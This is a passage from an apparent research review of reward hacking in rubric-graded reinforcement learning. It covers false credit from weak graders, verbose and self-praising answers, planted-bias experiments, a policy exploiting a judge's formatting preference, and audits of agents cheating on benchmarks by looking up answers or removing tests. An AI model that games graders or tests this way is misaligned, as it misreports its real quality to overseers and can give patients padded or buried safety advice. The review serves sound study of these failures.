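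The rate can rise because real gains slow down, even if the policy adds false credit no faster than before. Suppose each interval brings 10 points of false credit and 15 points of real gains, a rate of 40%. If the real gains later shrink to 5 points while the false credit stays at 10, the rate rises to 67%. Slowing real gains probably contributed to the rise in medicine. The panel's score for the weak-grader policy climbed from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then stopped improving and stood at 0.360 at step 450. The training grader's score kept rising almost to the end, so no one could tell from it that the real gains had stopped. The team also developed a warning signal that uses the policy's own probabilities and doesn't need a panel.

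The results were similar when the team ran the medical checkpoints on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which has different questions and rubrics, and used GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Policy trained with weak grader | Policy trained with strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) The final policy still scored well above the untrained model, so by these rubric-based scores the run counts as hacking under OpenAI's definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' narrower one.

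A more accurate grader can also be easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics problems with graders that compare its answers with a reference. On hard problems, the policy exploited a grader with an accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited another with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one. The more accurate grader was much more likely to accept certain worthless strings, such as a lone opening bracket, which the experimenters had taught the policy to produce occasionally. Ordinary answers rarely contain such strings, so measuring accuracy on them barely reveals the weakness.

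### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining the grader's mistake, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
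|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the reader to call an ambulance and unlock the front door | "Call an ambulance" |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Warns that aspirin is unsafe for people allergic to it | "Check with the dispatcher before taking anything" |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Advises chewing an aspirin | "Take a painkiller" |

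The mix of types of false credit barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have received more of the same types without finding new ones. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

Better instructions may not easily fix the first type. The grading prompt already told the graders to mark a criterion as not met if any part of it was missing, except where the criterion only listed examples, and the weak grader often failed to follow this rule.

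Fan and Yoon report a case in which the grader gave false credit. A patient with a stent asked how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The model being trained wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

To find out how much such credits depend on the required content, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer, one with everything that satisfied the criterion removed and one with only generic statements removed. The graders then marked both versions.

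| Training grader | Credits kept without the required content | Credits kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the drop from removing the required content was only 11 points larger than the drop from removing generic statements. Some of the original answers may have lacked the required content, so these figures aren't false-positive rates for a random sample of answers. But they show that much of the credit given to answers like those a policy writes in training didn't depend on meeting the criterion.

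Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these graders. The training score rose in both runs, while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. This was worse than the result of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where the panel's score rose at first and kept most of its gain.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A stronger grader reduces false credit, but it can't deduct points for faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults in the medical policy trained against the strong grader. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

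With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 (70%).

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
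|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy improved only on completeness, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Shan and Shao call this pattern verbosity exploitation.

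Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged it. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

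*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a RubricHub rubric that could lead a grader to favour a padded answer even if the grader applied every item correctly. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury, and a sentence or two would answer it. The rubric also rewards a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the use of two synonyms for the injury at least twice each. It has criteria for brevity as well, but an answer that meets the others will be long.

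The overall rating fell less after training with a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its untrained version.

The conflict was also milder on HealthBench's questions, where inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24 on these questions, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on about 57% of prompts, excluding ties.

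### Testing the explanation

Part of the rubric-free result may come from the judges' prompt, which instructed them to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The prompt also based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with one or two errors earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer that triples in length can therefore lose points even if the same proportion of its claims are wrong.

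In the team's own analysis, answers that met more of a prompt's inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was essentially unrelated to meeting those criteria (−0.01). More false statements are still bad for a patient, but the drop in factual correctness doesn't establish that the policy became more likely to get each claim wrong.

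These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they don't identify a single cause. Some other feature of training could have made the answers longer, and the longer answers could have incidentally met more criteria. A direct test would be to change the suspected cause and retrain the model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how a rubric's verdicts are combined into a score. Under a weighted sum, an answer that omits a critical instruction can make up the lost points with easier items. The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three random seeds for each method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policies on HealthBench using two separate sets of criteria, neither of which was used in training. The first set has criteria written for each conversation, and the second has criteria that physicians agreed on for use across conversations.

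| Training reward | Shared physician criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Ordinary rubric training raised one score and halved the other. The shared criteria include whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. In one answer from a trained model, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Shorter answers recovered almost none of the loss, which suggests that length doesn't fully explain it. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 32% of the loss, and asking the grader for one overall score recovered 38%.

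Adding up verdicts therefore causes part of the loss, at least in medicine. The study treats it as the main weakness, but more than 60% of the loss remained when the grader gave a single overall score instead. That change may alter how the grader reads an answer as well as how the points combine.

The same study supports the idea that rubrics reward inclusion. In edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a few medical terms.

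*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a cause in another way, by planting a known bias in the grader before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, so their exact percentages could change in a repeat run. The general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it also appeared in the three-seed medical experiment and in Fan and Yoon's runs. All of these experiments trained Qwen models with GRPO, and most used RubricHub. They don't show how often the problem occurs with other models or with rubrics that experts wrote for training.

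The larger gap is that language models supplied every reference score. The experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study marked answers by GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, so nobody knows how well the panel matches experts on the long answers that training produced. Judges can disagree widely on such answers. In the three-seed study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of science comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and strongly preferred the trained one in writing. The evidence for rubric failure is therefore much stronger in medicine than in science.

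### Rubric Dropout

If a policy exploits particular criteria because they count at every training step, randomly leaving some out might reduce the exploitation. Yang and colleagues, some of whom also work at Scale AI, tested this with Rubric Dropout. At each step, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same reduced list for all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The grader still marks the full rubric in one request, so the method requires no extra grading.

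A simple calculation shows why this might discourage shortcuts. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 6 points. One leads by 6 on a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both keep an average lead of 3 points. For a dropout rate $f$ and a lead of $d_k$ points on criterion $k$, the variance of the total is

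$$f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2.$$

The first answer's lead is always either 0 or 6, so its variance is 9. The second answer's lead has a variance of 1.5. The training signal is therefore noisier for answers that rely on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on other questions with other rubrics, using HealthBench's hard subset for medicine and the ResearchQA benchmark for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the stronger judge. The table shows the average scores it gave, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

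| Field and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average in these runs, and it helped most in science. But scores still fell after their peak. In the largest science model, the score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with half of the criteria dropped. In medicine, 37.2% of criteria still received credit from GPT-4o-mini but not from Claude, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

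The best scores were also nearly the same with and without dropout. The largest medical model peaked around step 240 at 31.2% without dropout, and it peaked at 31.5% with half of the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have done about as well. Dropout is useful mainly when the developer can't tell where the peak is, and finding it here required a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training grader.

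Most of these results come from single runs, and one of the larger gains in medicine did not repeat. The 4B model scored 26.2% with half of the criteria dropped, 3 points above the ordinary run, but a second run with the same setting scored 23.1%. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table could easily be chance. Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. With 60% dropped, the largest medical model scored slightly below the ordinary run.

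Some rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which makes dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing, dropping half of the criteria independently removes both only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. In their main comparison, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of field and model size. The 2.8-point lead came from the 4B medical model, which they trained twice with each method. The main comparison used the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

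Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed most. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with the largest medical model scoring 27.0% instead of 28.2%. New weights didn't help in the three-seed medical study either. These results are discouraging for one remedy Mahmoud and colleagues propose, reweighting categories of criteria, though neither experiment specifically shifted weight from criteria that check for inclusion to criteria that check for errors.

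Dropout can't add a missing criterion. If no item in the full rubric penalises a dangerous dose, none of the reduced rubrics will either. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that methods applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and it tries to repair the rubric before training instead. Yang and colleagues' evaluation couldn't detect every missing criterion, because both judges scored answers against a rubric.

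Other methods change what the grader checks. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, the developers of a research model called DR Tulu kept adding negative rules as new forms of hacking appeared in training. Fan and Yoon had the grader give three scores for each criterion, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims, and used the lowest. They also revised the rubric between stages and added a separate reward for including facts specific to the prompt. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than after ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. That gain doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the answers, but PubMedQA doesn't test whether the policy gives patients clear, relevant and safe advice.

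## Experiments that plant a known bias in the grader

The false credit in the previous section's training runs was unplanned, which made it hard to study. The researchers didn't know the true quality of the answers, so they used stronger models to estimate it. The graders had several weaknesses at once, so a rise in score had no single cause. The researchers also couldn't tell when the hacking began, because the policies were already earning false credit at the first measurement.

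Detecting when a grader accepts wrong answers takes outside information about which answers are correct, so better logs alone would not be enough. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts and accepts every correct answer. Such a grader could give identical verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The policy would receive the same rewards and change in the same way in both, so the logs would look the same, and any alarm based on them alone would go off equally often.

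*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids these problems with CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers add one known bias to a grader and record its effect separately from the rest of the grade.

### A bonus for one feature

CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and this is called the clean score. The other only checks whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The training reward is

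$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the clean score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.

Suppose a policy writes four replies to the chest-pain question, and the bonus goes to any reply that invites the reader to "feel free" to ask more.

| Reply | Clean score | Has the phrase | Training reward | Clean score minus mean (0.55) | Reward minus mean (0.80) |
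|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | +0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | no | 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | yes | 1.0 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| D | 0.3 | yes | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0 |

Without the bonus, training would reinforce A the most and discourage D the most. With it, training reinforces only C and discourages only B.

The team tested four biases.

| Bias | What earns the bonus |
|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words, such as "empower" in one dataset and "feel free" in the other |
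| Tone | Blessings and other warm closing phrases |
| Self-praise | A statement that the answer is good or meets the request |
| Format | A fixed layout, such as exactly three labelled parts |

The experiments planted each bias in two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, giving eight settings with one bias each. VerInstruct is a set of instruction-following tasks with constraints that can be checked. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

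### Dating the start of hacking

The team dates the onset of hacking to the first training step at which two measurements, each averaged over five neighbouring steps, both reach a threshold. The first measurement, the reward gap, is the average training reward minus the average clean score. The second, shortcut prevalence, is the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 in which text-matching rules find the feature.

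Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They take the most common step as the onset, and the earliest and latest steps as its range.

With a bonus of 0.5, those gaps mean 16% to 24% of all answers get it. The onset is therefore roughly when a fifth of the answers use the shortcut. The definition doesn't require the clean score to fall, so the onset doesn't show when the answers got worse.

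Prevalence among high-scoring answers exaggerates how common the shortcut is overall. The feature lowers the clean score an answer needs to count as high-scoring from 0.99 to 0.49. In the table of four replies, only C qualifies, so prevalence is 100% even though half the replies have the phrase.

As a check, five of the paper's authors labelled how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers from four runs, without seeing the training step or the reward. On average, pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time. So people can recognise these shortcuts fairly consistently, though this agreement doesn't confirm the onset dates.

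### When hacking appeared

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In these runs the training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
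| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench during the runs. The team suggests that these features were too rare in those datasets for the policy to discover them in time. The two earliest onsets of exploitation may reflect much the same behaviour, because "feel free to ask" is a polite closing phrase.

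### Why some biases are found sooner

The team's explanation is that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature already tends to appear in good answers. They measure this with the odds ratio in the last column, using answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They count an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5 and as poor otherwise. If a share $p$ of the good answers and a share $q$ of the poor ones have the feature, then

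$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

If 20% of good answers and 20% of poor answers contain the feature, the odds ratio is 1. If 12% of good answers and 20% of poor answers contain it, the odds ratio is (0.12/0.88) / (0.20/0.80), or about 0.55, which is close to the figures for self-praise.

The proposed mechanism is that training reinforces whole answers, so a phrase that often appears in good answers becomes more common along with them. The policy's answers then receive the bonus more often. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a related effect, in which even an unbiased reward model can amplify a bias if the biased answers are also better. Moya and colleagues derive a similar condition mathematically. In their model, accepted errors increase more easily when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

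Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. If the two were unrelated, both sets of three would fall in that order by chance 1 time in 36. But no feature was strongly associated with good answers, since the highest odds ratio was only 1.09. The clearest pattern is that self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, came late.

The smaller differences between ratios are unreliable. When the team used only the first 30 steps, the ratio for format on VerInstruct rose from 0.86 to 1.01, and the ratio for the lexical bias on HealthBench fell from 0.91 to 0.78. The team also varied the size of the bonus in these two settings and reports that the relationship held at all three sizes, but its figures show the opposite order at two of them.

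| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio | Onset | Lexical on HealthBench: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, format had the higher ratio but the later onset. The two settings use different datasets, which could explain the reversal, but the figures don't support the team's claim that the relationship is robust.

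Self-praise could also have come late because it was rare, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. A policy can't learn from a bonus it never receives. Lyu and colleagues tested the role of frequency using weaknesses that real graders already had. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the grader accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per step gives the expected number of rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a kind that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted half the time is rewarded about five times, while one that appears in 1% and is always accepted is rewarded fewer than three times.

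In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the grader, it started with the kind that had the highest product. The kind the grader accepted most often came first in only six of them. The policy exploited the grader only on hard problems. Correct answers are rare on those problems, so an accepted worthless answer has a larger advantage over the rest of its group.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these tricks first, because only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers used any of the 14 kinds. Their results on mathematics also may not hold for rubric grading.

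If frequency works the same way in CHERRL, self-praise may have come late because Qwen3-4B rarely praised its own answers at first. The size of the bonus makes this plausible. Even if self-praising answers had clean scores 0.1 lower on average, they would still earn 0.4 more than the others with the bonus, so training would strongly reinforce each one that appeared. The team doesn't report how common each feature was at the start alongside the odds ratios, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two explanations is right.

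### Why some biases grow faster

In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency increased by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format shortcut on VerInstruct.

The team thinks the three-part layout was harder for the policy to produce. To test this, they directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, running 300 trials per bias. It succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical feature, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

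Changing the bonus gave further evidence that a weak incentive was not holding back the format shortcut on VerInstruct. The shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If the incentive had been too weak, a larger bonus should have made the shortcut spread faster. The lexical shortcut on HealthBench spread much faster, going from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

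However, only one bias grew slowly, and difficulty may not be the only reason. VerInstruct tasks have their own constraints, and a required three-part layout may break some of them and lower the clean score. Comparing an easy layout with a hard one that fits the tasks equally well would help separate these explanations.

### What the trained models lost

The team then tested the trained models on other benchmarks. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, so it is the in-domain test for the models trained on VerInstruct. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

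| Planted bias | VerInstruct models: IFBench | Arena-Hard | HealthBench models: HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | | |
| Tone | | | 43.2 | 10.7 |

All six hacking models scored lower on the in-domain test than the model trained without a planted bias, by 6.0 to 9.6 points on IFBench and 3.0 to 11.3 points on HealthBench. Four of the six also scored below the untrained model, but the lexical and tone models on HealthBench stayed slightly above it. On these benchmark scores, those two would not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' narrower definition of hacking.

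The policy learned self-praise last, but self-praise caused the largest loss on both in-domain tests, so a late onset doesn't show that a bias is harmless.

The effect on Arena-Hard was smaller and less consistent. Compared with training without a planted bias, scores changed by −2.1 to +2.0 points. The self-praise model trained on VerInstruct gained two points there while losing 9.6 on IFBench. The team suggests that the Arena-Hard judge may itself favor some of the shortcuts. If so, checking with a second language model won't necessarily reveal that a policy is exploiting the first. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the differences may be noise.

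### How realistic a planted bonus is

CHERRL's bonus is much simpler than the false credit that real graders give. It is the same size for every prompt and doesn't depend on what else the answer contains. The false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues collected mostly came from the grader misjudging whether an answer met a particular criterion, so they varied with the question. Such errors may be harder for a policy to exploit with a single behavior that works on every prompt.

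The bonus is also large. HealthBench has about 11 criteria per question, so if they all had equal positive weight, a bonus of 0.5 would be worth more than five of them, and the smallest bonus the team tried, 0.3, would be worth about three. With a smaller bias, the shortcut might emerge later or not at all. In the lexical setting on HealthBench, it reached 20% prevalence at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0 and at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3.

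At least one of the planted biases also arises naturally. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with rubrics and an ordinary grader. In one run, they first fine-tuned the policy on answers that a teacher model had written with the rubric in view, then used reinforcement learning. By step 600, keyword matching flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for claims about their own quality or compliance. The grader gave full marks to one answer to a physics problem that described the derivation it was supposed to contain and claimed to be at least 7,000 words long.

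Wang and colleagues then had the same grader re-score the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for such claims alone. The run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the original score depended on how the grader treated these claims, even though no one had planted a bonus for them.

The policy's preparation before reinforcement learning greatly affected how much it exploited the grader. In another run, the teacher guided the policy word by word as it wrote its own answers, instead of giving it finished answers to imitate. After the same amount of reinforcement learning against the same grader, only 1.7% of this policy's answers were flagged, and re-scoring lowered its average score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

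### The clean score is also a model's verdict

CHERRL's clean score comes from a language model, which can have its own biases. "Clean" means only that the team added no bonus to the score. The policy also earns reward from this score, so it can exploit the clean judge's biases as well as the planted one. For example, if the clean judge gives too much credit to long answers, the clean score will rise as answers get longer, and the reward gap won't show it.

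This problem mostly doesn't affect the onset dates. The reward minus the clean score is just the bonus, so that difference measures how far the planted shortcut has spread, regardless of how accurate the clean judge is. Claims about quality depend much more on the clean judge's accuracy.

Yang and colleagues, who used a stronger judge to track hacking without a planted bias, explain that if a judge is always too generous by the same amount, its whole curve moves up, but this can't make the curve fall while the training reward rises. Errors that change as the policy's answers change could make it fall. For instance, if CHERRL's clean judge penalized self-praise more than an expert would, its score would fall further than the real quality of the answers.

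To check the clean score, two of the paper's authors graded answers from 24 training steps using the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper doesn't report whether the judge usually scored too high or too low, or whether the difference grew after hacking began. It also doesn't mention either grader having medical expertise, which matters for the HealthBench answers.

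IFBench gives better evidence that hacking did real damage, because it uses code rather than a language model to check whether an answer follows the instructions. All three hacking models trained on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model on IFBench.

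## Case reports and audits of real evaluation runs

A policy can also find a format bias that nobody planted. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case that Su's team found by accident while comparing reward mixes for another project. The team trained four small models on each of four task mixes, for 16 runs in total. Fifteen runs looked normal, but in the other, the score on a test of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred training steps.

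### One run in 16

That run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of questions with short known answers. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only "correct" earned a reward. The team tracked progress on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. But GPT-4o graded those answers too, so the new questions did not help expose a weakness in the grader.

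Su then searched each answer for the reference answer or its significant words. The table shows results at the end of training for a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Contained the reference | GPT-4o marked correct | Share of "correct" answers without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
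| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

In the odd run, GPT-4o marked 47 of the 150 answers correct, but 40 of those 47 did not contain the reference answer. Of all 150 answers, 10 contained it, compared with 12 before training, so there is no sign that the policy had learned more facts. Text matching is crude because it misses right answers phrased differently and credits wrong answers that mention the right name. Still, its figure was within 6 percentage points of GPT-4o's for the other three models, compared with a gap of about 25 points for this one.

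The 95% in the training curve and the 31.3% in the table are separate measurements, and Su doesn't explain the gap between them. Random variation from drawing 150 questions accounts for about 7 points either way. The rest could come from the questions, the checkpoint or the settings used to generate the answers. The 31.3% is safer to quote because Su checked those answers against the references. Nobody has reported such a check at the peak, so the amount of false credit there is unknown.

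Su also had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, and 95% to 97% of answers on SimpleQA and HotpotQA got the same grade every time. The false credit was therefore due to systematic bias rather than random error.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether layout alone earned credit, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to existing answers, with instructions to leave the content unchanged, and then grade them again. Su repeated this with a second reformatting model.

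| Answers | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, untrained | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA, untrained | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA, mixed rewards | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA only | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score by 12 points, which Su takes as evidence that GPT-4o favours structured answers in general. That is plausible, and the planted format bonus in the previous section shows that a policy can learn to exploit such a preference. But Su doesn't report checking that the reformatted answers kept their meaning. GPT-4o may be able to answer questions that a 4-billion-parameter model can't, and it could have corrected some answers or turned hedged guesses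 into firm claims while reformatting them. Searching the reformatted answers for the reference answers would have been an easy check.

Su also argues that the hacking policy gained little from reformatting because its style already suited the grader. The results are mixed. Reformatting by GPT-4o raised the policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the other models' scores. The three drops range from two to eight answers out of 150. The policy's style also went beyond layout, since it included an invented "Key context" section with false claims supporting the answer.

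After this run, the team replaced its long grading prompt, which had worked examples and rules for edge cases, with a five-line prompt that has the grader check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. Su reports no hacking in many later runs, but this doesn't show that the old prompt was the cause, because the team also lowered the sampling temperature, removed the "not attempted" grade and trained different models on different data. Hacking was also rare to begin with. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of hacking, another 16 runs with the old prompt would have had a 36% chance of all being clean. A better test would repeat the original configuration several times with each prompt.

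### Cheating in agent evaluations

Su's team noticed the problem because one curve looked absurd, but an agent that cheats on only a few tasks may still get an ordinary score, so someone has to read the logs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many logs to read by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models read each log, along with the benchmark's known kinds of cheating, the original score and the intended solution. The models rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, though the models may have missed others.

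CAISI counted a success as cheating if it defeated the purpose of the task, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. The reason, given in its *Background*, is that an unintended solution spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood. The next table combines the shares that Hamin and Edelman give with the counts by model.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of logs (at least) | Models |
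|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or fitted the code to the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | Caused the required effect by another route | 4.8% | At least five models |

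The percentages pool all the models, which hides how uneven the cases were. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench problems, so o4-mini's five cases are 0.2% of all the logs but 1% of its own. On CVE-Bench, the cases clustered in particular tasks and several models found the same loopholes, so the 4.8% mainly measures how many loopholes those 15 tasks had.

The instructions were also part of the problem. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the original CVE-Bench prompt never said that the agent had to use the specified vulnerability. The prompt forbade looking up any additional information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the source code. CAISI has since rewritten these rules and now runs its coding evaluations offline. It also suggests that evaluators discard runs that break the rules or mark them as failures.

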